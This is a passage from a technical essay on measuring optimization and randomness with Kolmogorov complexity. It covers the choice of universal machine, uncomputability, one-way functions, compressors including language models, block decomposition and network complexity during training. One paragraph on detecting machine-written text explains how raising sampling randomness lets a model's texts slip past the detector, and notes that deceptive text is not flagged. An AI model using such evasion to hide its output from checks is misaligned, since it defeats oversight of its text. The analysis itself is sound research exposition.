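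Bédard takes the close agreement between definitions of sophistication based on sets, distributions and functions as a sign that sophistication is robust. This agreement addresses the choice of model class but not the choice of machine. If we fix the machines and let the slack grow with the logarithm of the string's length, the slack will eventually exceed any fixed penalty for switching between them. At 1,000 bits, however, that logarithm is only about 10.

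In *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), the three researchers conclude that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively. In their talk, they call the arguments for this general conclusion informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

### Very small machines

One remedy is to agree on a machine too small to hide information in. Researchers have long competed to build the smallest universal machine, but which one is smallest depends on how we measure size. *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines* (2009) lists machines with 7 states and 4 symbols, 5 states and 5 symbols, and 4 states and 6 symbols, and cites Shannon's finding that designers can trade states for symbols. A small machine may also need long programs.

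Newer designs aim for short programs as well. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several, so that theorems can give actual numbers in place of unspecified constants. The best-developed design is binary lambda calculus, which John Tromp invented in 2004. It encodes the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program is a function, directly in bits. Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives a universal machine written in its own language in 232 bits. His other results include:

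- A 55-bit program prints 65,536 ones.
- A 167-bit program lists which numbers are prime, without end.
- A program that marks its own end can print any string, given the string's length, with at most 188 bits of overhead.

The assumed 100 bits for B and 400 for C are therefore plausible on this machine.

Tromp also gives an actual value for the constant. He wrote an interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal programming language with eight instructions, in 829 bits, using a version of his own language that reads whole bytes. Marking the end of the Brainfuck program takes another 8 bits. A 1,000-bit string with a deficiency of 900 in Brainfuck would therefore have a deficiency of at least about 60 in Tromp's language, but a deficiency of 600 in Brainfuck would not guarantee any deficiency in Tromp's language.

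A short self-interpreter doesn't prove that a machine is simple, because we can give any machine a one-bit instruction that means "run what follows". A short interpreter written in another language is better evidence. The IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, has an interpreter for this machine in 650 bytes (5,200 bits), and Justine's web page (2022) has one that runs on Linux in 383 bytes.

Requiring the machine to be small also limits what an observer can gain by trying many machines and reporting only the best score. A fixed language for describing machines has fewer than 2^233 descriptions of at most 232 bits, too few to provide a rigged machine for more than a tiny share of the 2^1000 strings. If an observer tried all of these machines on a record of fair tosses, the probability that the best score would reach 600 bits is at most 2^233 × 2^-600, or 2^-367.

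### Whether some machines are better behaved

Solomonoff's definition of a universal machine is stricter than Kolmogorov's, but adopting it does not narrow the range of possible complexities. Kolmogorov asked only that a machine's shortest descriptions never exceed any other machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff required that the machine be able to imitate any other machine when a fixed string precedes the program. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, some machine meets Solomonoff's and gives every string exactly the same complexity.

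They also show how to tune a machine by reserving a set of 10-bit code words. One code word calls the original machine, and each of the others calls a useful operation, such as swapping the two halves of a pair. Each operation adds at most 10 bits to a description, and no string's complexity rises by more than 10 bits. This is useful for proofs that need explicit constants, but people who favor different operations will still build different machines.

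Even broad properties of complexity can depend on the machine. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) constructs a universal machine for which no fast program can decide which programs halt, even if it can look up the complexity of any string. Earlier researchers had shown that, for another universal machine, a fast program can decide this just by looking up which strings are random. Milovanov's construction resembles U′. Programs that begin with a fixed number of zeros run an ordinary machine, and those that begin with a 1 give chosen strings short descriptions.

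Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either, because the observer must then choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages produce the same class of priors as single machines.

### Fixing the machine and stating the prior

The 2^-k bound on false alarms holds on every universal machine, including U′, provided the observer chooses the machine before the outcome is known. If someone had built U′ first and a coin had then produced A, the 999-bit score would be justified, because the machine would have contained a correct prediction. A machine fixed in advance can still miss a pattern, as the one that requires 900 zeros does, but it can't make false alarms more common than the bound allows.

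An observer who chooses the machine afterwards can subtract the bits needed to describe it. Describing U′ takes about 1,000 bits, which cancels A's score. Kosoy's measure of agency likewise subtracts the length of the machine as well as that of the goal. Describing the machine also requires a language, so a choice of language always remains.

Sterkenburg explains that choosing a universal machine is mathematically equivalent to choosing the prior weights of the hypotheses. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if two machines differ by at most c bits, the weights they give a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about 10^60 for c = 100.

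We can at least make the prior visible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes agreeing on one minimal machine and listing any further knowledge as a separate input, so that its influence on the results is explicit. Suppose an observer adds a library of mathematical constants, which shortens C's description from 400 bits to 20. C's deficiency rises from 600 bits to 980, and readers can see that 380 of those bits came from the library.

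Bauwens and colleagues suggest that a large language model could play this role, because it assigns probabilities to texts and draws on much of what people have written. Observers would still have to agree on a model and its training data. But if the model's weights were fixed before the outcome occurred, it would meet the condition for the bound.

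## Uncomputability and outcomes that pass for noise

Once we fix a universal machine, every string has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, but no program can calculate it for every string. Running all the shorter programs to see which of them print the string doesn't work in general, because some programs never halt and there is no general way to tell which.

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. We could add a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many shorter programs. If the loop takes 1,000 bits, the resulting program of 11,000 bits prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K would lead to the same contradiction, because we could raise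 the threshold N, which takes only about log2 N bits to write down.

Kolmogorov stated without proof in 1965 that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives a stronger version. Even a program that outputs the complexity of only some strings, and is always correct when it does, can do so for only finitely many.

### Approaching K from above

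We can still approach K(x) from above by running all the shorter programs for longer and longer. The best length found so far falls until it reaches K(x), but we can't tell when it has, because a shorter program might still be running. Grünwald and Vitányi add that the procedure is far too slow to be useful. Whatever fixed number of steps and margin of error we choose, the estimate is too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

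Finding a short description of a string is evidence that it didn't come from fair coin tosses. If the shortest program found for a 1,000-bit string has 700 bits, the randomness deficiency is at least 300 bits, and fair tosses produce a deficiency that large with a probability of at most 2^-300. Stopping the search early can only make the deficiency look smaller, so we may miss patterns but won't get extra false alarms. If the search finds no short program, the string could still be either a record of coin tosses or D, the best low-autocorrelation string, whose short program could need 2^800 steps.

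An estimate of complexity can be close for almost every string and still be wrong about the ones a detector is looking for, such as B, C and D. By the earlier count of programs, guessing 1,000 for every 1,000-bit string is within 10 bits for all but about one string in a thousand. Guessing 990 is off by more than 10 bits only for strings with a complexity below 980, about one in a million. Ishkuvatov and Musatov (2019), in *On Approximate Uncomputability of the Kolmogorov Complexity Function*, proved that no computable function does much better. With a precision of d bits, the share of errors can't shrink much faster than 2^-2d as the strings get longer.

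They also show that every computable time limit leaves some patterns undetected. For a share of strings proportional to 2^-d, removing the limit shortens the best description by at least d bits. Only about a share 2^-d of strings can be shortened by d bits at all, so under any such limit, a fixed fraction of these compressible strings, perhaps a small one, looks almost incompressible.

### What axioms can prove

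Mathematical proof does not get around the problem. In 1974 Chaitin measured axioms in bits and found a limit on what they can prove about complexity. Suppose that a set of axioms and a program for checking proofs together take 10,000 bits. If the axioms could prove that some string has a complexity of at least 20,000 bits, another program could search all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the string. That program would need only about 10,500 bits, so the proved statement would be false. Axioms that prove only true statements therefore can't prove that any particular string has a complexity of at least 20,000 bits.

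Yet almost all long strings are far more complex than that. The probability that a record of a million fair tosses has a complexity below 999,900 bits is less than 2^-100, but these axioms can't prove that any particular record has a complexity of even 20,000 bits. Adding axioms raises the limit by only about the number of bits needed to state them. A is short enough that the limit doesn't rule out a proof, but the proof would still have to rule out every shorter program.

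In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett describes a similar asymmetry for logical depth, the running time of near-shortest programs. We can prove that a deep string is deep, with exponential effort, by running all the fast programs and finding a shorter description of each program that outputs the string. But we can't prove that a shallow string is shallow, because we would have to show that some fast program for it can't be described much more briefly.

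He adds that although nobody can prove that a particular string is random, we can prove that a process such as coin tossing produces random strings with high probability. Our confidence that A is noise therefore has to come from knowing that coin tossing produced it.

### Sources of a known type

Partial knowledge of the source also helps. In *A Safe Approximation for Kolmogorov Complexity*, Bloem, Mota and colleagues (2014) assume that the outcome comes from a source in a known class. They construct a computable estimate of K, and the probability that it is off by more than k bits falls exponentially with k.

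For example, suppose the outcome x comes from an unknown one of 1,024 coins with known biases. We average x's probability over all the coins and take −log2 of the average as our estimate of K(x). The average is at least 1/1,024 of the true coin's probability, so the estimate exceeds the true coin's code length by at most 10 bits. By the same argument as for randomness deficiency, K(x) is 50 or more bits below that code length with probability at most 2^-50, so the same bound holds for the probability that the estimate is at least 60 bits too high.

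The guarantee fails if the true source is not in the class, which is a serious limitation for a test meant to identify the kind of source. Vitányi regards the method as formalizing his own earlier assumption that natural data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor can find, and no complicated constructs such as π. He notes that the analysis does not yet supply concrete classes of sources.

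### A short description that nobody can find

F is a run of 1,000 ones, encrypted with a 128-bit key. If the universal machine's library includes the cipher, F has a description of about 230 bits, 128 for the key and about 100 for the instruction to print ones, so its randomness deficiency is about 770 bits. Unlike the short program for D, this program runs almost instantly, but it is hard to find.

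An observer could try all 2^128 keys, but a computer testing 10^18 keys per second would need nearly 800 times the age of the universe to finish. If someone supplies the key, checking it takes moments and the result is decisive. At most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings turn into all ones under some key, so the probability that a fair coin would produce one of them is at most 2^-872.

Cryptographers describe this situation with two definitions. In both, a program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The program may use random bits.

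- A *one-way function* is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. An efficient program can calculate it. But given the output for a random input, every efficient program has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it.
- A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. No efficient test can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage.

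"Negligible" means shrinking faster than 1/n^c for every c, where n is the length of the input. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Multiplying two large primes is one candidate for such a function.

F's cipher should act as a pseudorandom generator with the key as its seed, so its stream has to pass every fast test for randomness, including tests for compressibility. Because B is all ones, F is the cipher's stream with every bit flipped. If a fast program could shorten most strings like F by 20 bits, the cipher would be broken, because the program could do the same for fewer than one in a million records of coin tosses and would therefore reliably tell the two apart.

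Bennett calls an object *cryptic* if finding a near-shortest program for it takes a long computation. He also imagines an Earth where pseudorandom choices replaced every chance event in its history. Its complex objects would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but if the generator were secure, no feasible test could reveal this.

The earlier link between optimization power and compressibility still holds for F. The objective "become all ones when decrypted with this key" gives F the full 1,000 bits of optimization power and takes about 230 bits to state, which guarantees a deficiency of about 770 bits. But an observer without the key can't detect any of that deficiency.

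A detector can therefore support the claim that something optimized an outcome, but it can never show that nothing did. Even knowing K(x) would not be enough, because E, the lowest-energy state of the magnet, is both optimized and incompressible.

### The Liu–Pass theorem

F depends on one particular cipher, but Liu and Pass (2020) proved a general connection between one-way functions and K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Unlike K, K^t is computable, because we can run every candidate program for t steps. For a 1,000-bit string, however, this could mean running about 2^1000 programs.

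Let the time limit t(n) be any polynomial in the string's length n that is at least (1 + ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. The theorem states that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is *mildly hard on average*, meaning that there is a polynomial p such that every efficient program fails to compute K^t for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the strings of length n, once n is large enough. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) stresses that the theorem concerns description length under a time limit, not the certification of randomness without one.

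Liu and Pass use a pseudorandom generator to show that one-way functions make K^t hard to compute. Random strings almost always have a K^t close to their length. The generator's outputs have a lower K^t because the seed and the generator's program are enough to produce them. A program that always computed K^t correctly could therefore distinguish these outputs from random strings.

But a program that is only usually right might fail on exactly those outputs. With a 128-bit seed, they make up at most a fraction 2^-872 of all 1,000-bit strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits, a multiple of log n, and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. If it stretched 980 bits to 1,000, its outputs could make up about a millionth of all strings. A program that erred on fewer than one string in a billion would then have to be right about nearly all of them. (Strictly,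 the generator needs these properties only for some of its seeds.)

The proof of the converse uses a function that is hard to reverse if K^t is hard to compute. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and the result. Reversing it for a given ℓ and string z means finding a program of ℓ bits that prints z within t steps. Anyone who could do this reliably could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first ℓ that worked would be K^t(z). So if K^t is hard to compute, reversing the function must fail for a noticeable share of inputs, and a standard construction turns such a function into a fully one-way function.

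Approximating K^t is no easier. Guessing n for every n-bit string is accurate to within d log2 n bits for all but about a fraction 1/n^d of strings. For n = 1,000 and d = 2, the error is at most 20 bits for all but about one string in a million. Any efficient program that did even slightly better could be used to break one-way functions.

### Sources that are not uniform

The theorem averages over all strings of a given length, and optimized outcomes may be too rare among them to affect the average. Later versions allow other sources of strings. According to *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024), Ilango, Ren and Santhanam showed that one-way functions exist if and only if K itself, with no time limit, is hard on average for some source that an efficient program can sample. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*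 (2024) gives a similar result for finding a nearly shortest description.

If there are no one-way functions, then for any efficient source, some efficient program could approximate K for most of the source's outputs, at least at infinitely many lengths. This is consistent with K being uncomputable, because the program could still fail on rare outputs. For typical outputs, as with the 1,024 coins, K is close to the code length given by the source's probabilities. No cipher could then reliably hide outcomes like F from efficient tests.

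Another version concerns the symmetry of shared information, which holds when running time is unlimited. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) mentions a proof that the breakdown of this symmetry under a time limit also characterizes one-way functions. If factoring is hard, the symmetry would break down in this way for two large primes and their product, the earlier example of relative depth. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to one-way puzzles, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions.

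### Whether one-way functions exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient program could reverse any function that can be computed efficiently. Quanta Magazine reports that cryptographers have not proved that any function now in use is one-way, and rely on those that have survived attacks.

Breaking particular ciphers does not settle whether one-way functions exist either. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. A flaw in one function removes only that candidate. Levin constructed a function that is one-way, at least in a weak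 sense, if any function is, so an efficient method of reversing it would show that no one-way functions exist. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves the question open too, because the new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes longer than any fixed power of n.

These theorems describe what happens as strings and keys grow, but F has a fixed 128-bit key, so whether it passes for noise depends on its particular cipher. If someone found a fast way to recover the key, the same 1,000 bits would go from passing every feasible test to failing one by about 770 bits.

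## Estimates from real compressors

Practical tests search for a few kinds of pattern, usually with a file compressor such as gzip, instead of searching for the shortest program. Like any incomplete search for short programs, a compressor can miss patterns, but if we choose it before we know the outcome, it can't cause more false alarms than the 2^-k bound allows.

### Lempel-Ziv compressors

*DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) defines the format that gzip uses. The format represents a file as a list of bytes and pointers, where a pointer is an instruction to go back a certain distance and copy what is there. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv invented this method. A pointer can copy 3 to 258 bytes, starting at most 32,768 bytes back. Huffman coding then gives frequent items shorter codes.

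B, the string of 1,000 ones, fills 125 identical bytes. We can encode it as one byte followed by an instruction to go back one byte and copy 124 bytes. This works because a copy can include bytes it has just written. In the format's standard code, this takes 36 bits: 3 for a header, 9 for the byte, 12 for the length, 5 for the distance and 7 for an end marker. The zlib library adds six bytes, which brings the file to about 11 bytes, or 88 bits.

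The method's limits are clearer with longer strings. Suppose B, C and D are each a million bits (125,000 bytes) long, with D the best low-autocorrelation string of that length. zlib's *Technical Details* gives the figures we need to estimate the results.

| String | Assumed shortest program, in bits | zlib output, in bits | Deficiency found |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, all ones | 100 | At least 969 | About 999,000 |
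| C, digits of π | 400 | About 1,000,368 | None |
| D, best low-autocorrelation string | 400 | Probably about 1,000,368 | None |

The figure for B comes from the limit on pointers. Each pointer copies at most 258 bytes and takes at least two bits, so the output can't be smaller than 1/1032 of the input. This limit hardly matters for the test, but it makes the compressed size grow in proportion to the string's length, whereas a program needs only a few more bits to print a much longer run. In zlib's example, 50 megabytes of zeros shrank to about 49 kilobytes, although a code designed for long runs could store them in five bytes.

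C gives the compressor nothing useful to copy. If the digits of π behave like coin tosses, as they appear to, a given sequence of three bytes has only about a 0.2 percent chance of appearing in the previous 32,768 bytes. Even when it does appear, a pointer to it takes about as many bits as the three bytes themselves. zlib therefore stores the data unchanged and adds five bytes for each block of 16 kilobytes. The file has eight blocks, so it grows by 46 bytes, including the fixed six bytes. D very probably grows by the same amount, and so would million-bit versions of A, E and F.

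The method can also miss plain repetition. If a file consists of 40,000 random bytes followed by an exact copy of them, the second half is redundant, but the method's pointers can't reach back far enough to encode it as a copy. LZMA2, the compressor in the program 7-Zip, can point much further back and would detect the repetition. The method can also miss copies that aren't aligned to bytes. If we write a random block of 8,001 bits twice, the second copy starts one bit off a byte boundary, so its bytes almost never match those of the first.

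Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* that popular compressors exploit only statistical regularities and are therefore no closer to Kolmogorov complexity than Shannon entropy is. For example, a list of the whole numbers in order follows an obvious rule, but a search for repeats largely misses it. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, makes the same distinction between apparent randomness (high entropy) and true randomness (high Kolmogorov complexity). The comparison with entropy slightly understates what gzip can detect. Gzip finds a single copied passage of random bytes if the copy is near enough to the original, while counting short blocks would not reveal it.

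### Language models as compressors

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or character. *Arithmetic coding* turns these probabilities into a compressed file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the text "AIXI":

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. "A" has a probability of 0.45 and gets the part from 0 to 0.45.
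2. Divide that part among the possible second letters. "I" has a probability of 0.6 after "A" and gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36.
3. Continue to the end of the text, then write down a binary fraction that identifies the final interval. Here that takes seven bits, 0101010.

The width of the final interval is the probability of the whole text, so the file has about −log2 P(text) bits. A reader with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

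Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of several kinds of data. Their largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained mainly on text. The figures are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original.

| Data | gzip | LZMA2 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 32.3 | 23.0 | 8.3 |
| Image patches | 70.7 | 57.9 | 48.0 |
| Recorded speech | 36.4 | 29.9 | 21.0 |
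| Random bytes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla achieved this on separate 2,048-byte pieces, while gzip could search the previous 32 kilobytes for repeats and LZMA2 had practically no limit. On pieces of the same size, gzip reduced the text only to 48.1 percent of its original size.

The table leaves out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and including them raises the figure for text from 8.3 to 14,008 percent. As with a universal machine, only an observer who fixed the model before the outcome occurred can leave its parameters out.

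Small models can beat standard compressors even when their parameters are counted in the compressed size. Delétang and colleagues trained one with 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, and it reduced a larger sample of Wikipedia to 17.7 percent of its original size, parameters included. But it more than doubled the size of the speech recordings. *Diffuse to Compress* (2026) mentions a similar result for small pretrained models, which beat standard compressors with their size included but performed poorly on kinds of data that were not in their training set. Such a model could easily miss a simple pattern in an unfamiliar format.

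Newer work also finds this advantage over standard compressors. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report files 2.4 to 2.7 times smaller than those of xz, the strongest traditional compressor they tested. They also had to solve a problem that affects any description length taken from a language model. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. In 16-bit arithmetic, (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0, but 2048 + (1 − 2048) gives 1. If the sender and the reader add in different orders, their probabilities can differ slightly, and a single mismatch corrupts the rest of the text. The sum of −log2 probabilities is therefore the length of a real description only if the reader can reproduce the model's calculations exactly.

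*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the view that these models do not weigh programs by their length. An example from Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, shows how compression by a language model can differ from compression by a short program. The 74-byte (592-bit) sequence consists of an arbitrary list, three runs of evenly spaced numbers and a copy of part of the list. gzip made it longer. A language model encoded it in 416 bits, using only 2 bits for the next number in a run with steps of three but 11 when a new run began. A short program that defined the five parts and joined them took 320 bits.

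A model that writes programs could therefore find patterns that token-by-token prediction misses, and in principle it could compress C by recognizing π. Yoran and colleagues tested this approach on audio, text and DNA. Llama 3.1 405B's programs failed to reproduce the data 78 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's failed 40 percent of the time. Both models date from 2024, so these rates don't show what current models can do.

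The method can't produce a false pattern, since anyone can run the program and compare its output with the data. *The program is still there* (2026) adds a check, which is to search for a program using only the first part of a record and see whether it also produces the rest. A short program could hardly do this by accident.

### Tables of small machines

Compressors are useless for very short strings, because the fixed parts of the file outweigh any saving. For such strings, Hector Zenil and his collaborators developed the *coding theorem method*, or CTM. It uses Levin's theorem in reverse. If random programs often print a string, the string must have a short description.

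The programs are Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. There are (4n + 2)^(2n) such machines with n states and two symbols, which for n = 5 is about 27 trillion. Researchers run them from a blank tape and record what the halting ones print. If a fraction D(s) of these machines print the string s, its score is

CTM(s) = −log2 D(s).

There are already about 10^17 machines with six states, so researchers can only sample them. *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems* (2017) reports that the tables covered all strings of up to 12 bits.

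The choice of machine matters most for short strings, which is an obvious objection to the method. In response, *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2015) reports that other descriptions of Turing machines, and cellular automata, give similar scores. This is some evidence that the rankings are stable, but it concerns a few similar kinds of tiny machine. The paper also claims that the method can find the programs behind patterns such as the digits of π. That means little at 12 bits, because a small machine that prints the first 12 binary digits of π (110010010000) need not be calculating π.

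For longer strings they use the *block decomposition method*, or BDM. It cuts the string into blocks short enough for the table and adds up

CTM(b) + log2 m(b)

over every distinct block b, where m(b) is the number of times b occurs. A million ones contain 83,333 blocks of 12 ones, with four bits left over. A string that at least one five-state machine prints can't score above about 45 bits, because there are only 27 trillion machines. The repetition adds 16 bits, so B's total is at most about 61 bits, apart from the remainder. That is far below gzip's 969.

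The formula fails on a million fair coin tosses. All 4,096 possible blocks of 12 bits will almost certainly occur, each about 20 times. Even if every block scores 45 bits, the total is only about 4,096 × (45 + 4.3), or 200,000 bits, whereas the true description length is close to a million. The formula omits the bits needed to record the order of the blocks. An observer who treated the score as a description length would conclude that fair tosses have a deficiency of about 800,000 bits.

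*An Algorithmic Information Calculus* presents it as an advantage that BDM never exceeds Kolmogorov complexity. A test against chance instead needs an estimate that is never too low. The observer can avoid the false alarm by comparing the score with those of random strings of the same length. But then C looks random too, because its blocks occur about equally often and give a sum close to that of a random string. D probably looks random as well.

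Zenil and his collaborators acknowledge part of the problem in their 2016 paper, which says that BDM behaves like Shannon entropy when it loses accuracy. In *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026), Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues point out that BDM gives a lower estimate when blocks repeat exactly, but not when they are related in some other way, such as a block and its mirror image. They propose a version that can describe one block, or the program for it, in terms of another. Finding the best set of such links is NP-hard, and they offer a plan for implementing the method. The new formula keeps the same term for repetition, so it still doesn't record the order of the blocks.

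### Decompression time as an estimate of depth

A compressed file is a short description, and decompressing it takes time. In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) used decompression time to estimate logical depth, apparently for the first time.

They collected 56 pictures of faces, circuit boards, handwriting, walls, fractals, plain surfaces, random dots and other subjects, and reduced each to 600 by 600 black and white pixels. They saved the pictures in the PNG format, which uses DEFLATE, and ran two further programs to make the files as small as possible. Then they timed the decompression in at least 30 runs, putting the pictures in a different random order each time. To reduce disturbances, they switched off background services, warmed up the processor and cleared the memory cache.

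The decompression times fell into eight clearly separate groups. Pictures of microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals took longest. Random dots, which had some of the largest files, were in the second-fastest group, next to plain surfaces. Most pictures landed close to their color-reversed versions. Decompression time showed no significant correlation with file size, so it was at least measuring something other than size.

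A separate test started with a white picture and added random black lines in 100 steps until the picture was almost entirely black. The decompression time rose, leveled off and then fell. It also jumped at certain points, possibly because the compressor switched from one kind of pattern to another.

The ranking matches most people's idea of a complex picture, but the researchers had no other standard to compare it against. They chose the pictures by hand to cover a range of apparent complexity and then judged the results by eye. The differences in time were also small. The slowest picture took 2.46 times as long as the fastest, while the largest file was about 160 times the size of the smallest.

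A more basic problem is that DEFLATE cannot represent a deep object as a short file. Each item in the list produces at least one byte, so decompression time can grow only roughly in proportion to the size of the picture. If D were one of the pictures, PNG would store its bits unchanged and unpack them at once, although D's short program may need 2^200 steps. Zenil and colleagues call the decompression time a lower limit on depth, but it is an upper limit if the compressed file is close to the shortest description, because a program of similar length might be faster. If the file is much longer than necessary, the time gives no limit.

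Timings also depend heavily on the software. In one language-model compressor, Yan and colleagues found that 68 percent of the decompression time for Wikipedia text went to copying probabilities between processors and to slow arithmetic coding. Removing this overhead made decompression 2.3 to 3 times faster without changing the output. This speedup is about as large as the whole range of times in the image study.

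### Detecting machine-written text

A language model's probabilities can also help to show whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The detector calculates the text's code length,

−Σ log2 P(token | all earlier tokens),

and divides by the number of tokens. Machine-written text tends to use words that the model considers likely, so a low average suggests a machine. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this code length is an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, once we fix the model, the division into tokens and the formatting rules.

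A compressor such as gzip can do the same job more crudely. We compress a sample of machine-written text alone, then with the new text attached, and use the difference in size to estimate the new text's conditional complexity given that sample. Repeating this with a sample of human writing shows which sample helps more in compressing the new text. gzip can only match text within the previous 32 kilobytes, so only the end of each sample can help.

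The error rate of such a detector depends on the length of the text, the writer and the model. Suppose a model's own texts average 2.5 bits per token and people's texts average 3.5, with single tokens varying independently with a standard deviation of 3 bits. A detector that flags every text averaging below 3 bits misclassifies about 1 percent of each kind at 200 tokens and about 12 percent at 50. If a person's plain, predictable style averages exactly 3 bits, the detector flags half of that person's texts, however long they are. Setting the model to choose less likely words can raise its texts above the threshold, so the detector misses them. An error rate measured on one model and one kind of writing may not hold for others.

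The detector measures how closely a text matches the model's distribution. If a model has memorized the Gettysburg Address, the speech gets a very short code and looks machine-written. A weather report and an attempt at fraud by the same model can have the same average code length, although only the fraud is meant to deceive.

Selection for a goal can have almost no effect on randomness deficiency. Suppose a model writes 1,024 drafts and a program keeps the most persuasive. With the model's distribution as the null distribution, the chosen draft typically has about 10 bits of optimization power. But choosing among 1,024 drafts can make any kind of text at most 1,024 times as likely. The probability that the chosen draft has a randomness deficiency of 30 bits or more, measured against the model, is therefore at most 2^10 × 2^-30, or about one in a million. To detect the 10 bits, an observer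 has to suspect that persuasiveness was the objective and score the text for it.

### The complexity of networks during training

Description length can also measure what a network has learned. We describe its training data in two parts, first the network's weights and then the bits needed to correct its predictions. Storing every weight in full greatly overstates the length of the first part. Ordinary compressors don't help much. Delétang and colleagues reduced the weights of a network with 38 million parameters only to 92 percent of their original size with gzip and 89 percent with LZMA2. Researchers get much shorter descriptions by rounding the weights or replacing large tables of weights with products of smaller ones, as long as the network still works.

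The best-known pattern in such measurements is that a network's estimated complexity rises while it memorizes its training examples and falls as it begins to generalize to new ones. This pattern occurs in *grokking*, when a network generalizes much later than it memorizes, often suddenly.

Suppose, for example, that a network is trained to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after dividing by 97. There are 9,409 possible pairs, and the network trains on half of them. Each answer takes about 6.6 bits to store, so memorizing the training answers takes about 31,000 bits, while the rule might take a few hundred. Once the network has learned the rule, it no longer needs the stored answers, so its shortest description can shrink.

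According to Sakabe and colleagues, researchers have also used BDM to study grokking, and in networks with binary weights it tracked training more closely than entropy did. But because BDM ignores the order of blocks, rearranging the blocks of a network's weights could destroy what the network has learned without changing its score.

Training does not reliably find the simplest network. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, 2025) designed a training objective that rewards a short total description. They prove that objectives of this kind can approach the best possible two-part description, up to a constant, as the network's size and running time grow. For one algorithmic task, they built by hand a simple solution that scored well on their objective and generalized well, but standard training from random weights failed to find it. A high measured complexity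 may therefore reflect a failure of training more than a difficult task.

A fall in complexity doesn't show that a network has acquired a goal. The network that learned to add follows a rule without ranking any outcomes. A network that controls a heater might replace a long table of stored responses with the thermostat's 30-bit rule or the planner's 170-bit description. Either change would make the network simpler, but only the planner's description would introduce the internal search that worries Filan. Epiplexity has a similar limit, since it measures how much a network can learn from the data, whether or not the data came from something with a goal.

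### Behavior and altered environments

In the closest of these experiments to a test on agents, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér applied CTM to records of ants, fruit flies and rats. They estimated depth from the running time of the smallest machine that prints each sequence. They found nonrandom patterns in the flight of flies that received no outside stimulus. They also confirmed that genetically modified rats behaved randomly when they faced competitors whose choices they could not outguess. Random choices can be the best strategy against an opponent that exploits every pattern, so behavior that serves a goal may be as incompressible as A.

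None of these experiments compares an environment that an AI agent has altered with one left alone, so they give no error rate for detecting an agent's changes. The result of such a comparison would also depend on what the record of the environment contains. Suppose a robot puts 100 shuffled books in alphabetical order by title. Describing a random order takes about 525 bits, while the sorted order can be described briefly to anyone who has the titles. But if the record lists only stock numbers unrelated to the titles, gzip will compress the list for the sorted shelf about as much as the list for the shuffled one.

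## Assembly theory's test on molecules

Scientists who look for alien life have a similar problem. They want to recognize the products of living things without knowing the chemistry involved, but lifeless chemistry also makes a vast range of molecules. A group around the chemist Leroy Cronin and the astrobiologist Sara Walker developed assembly theory and proposes looking for molecules that take many steps to build and are present in many identical copies. The group has tried this on real samples, including some whose origin the analysts did not know.

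### The assembly index

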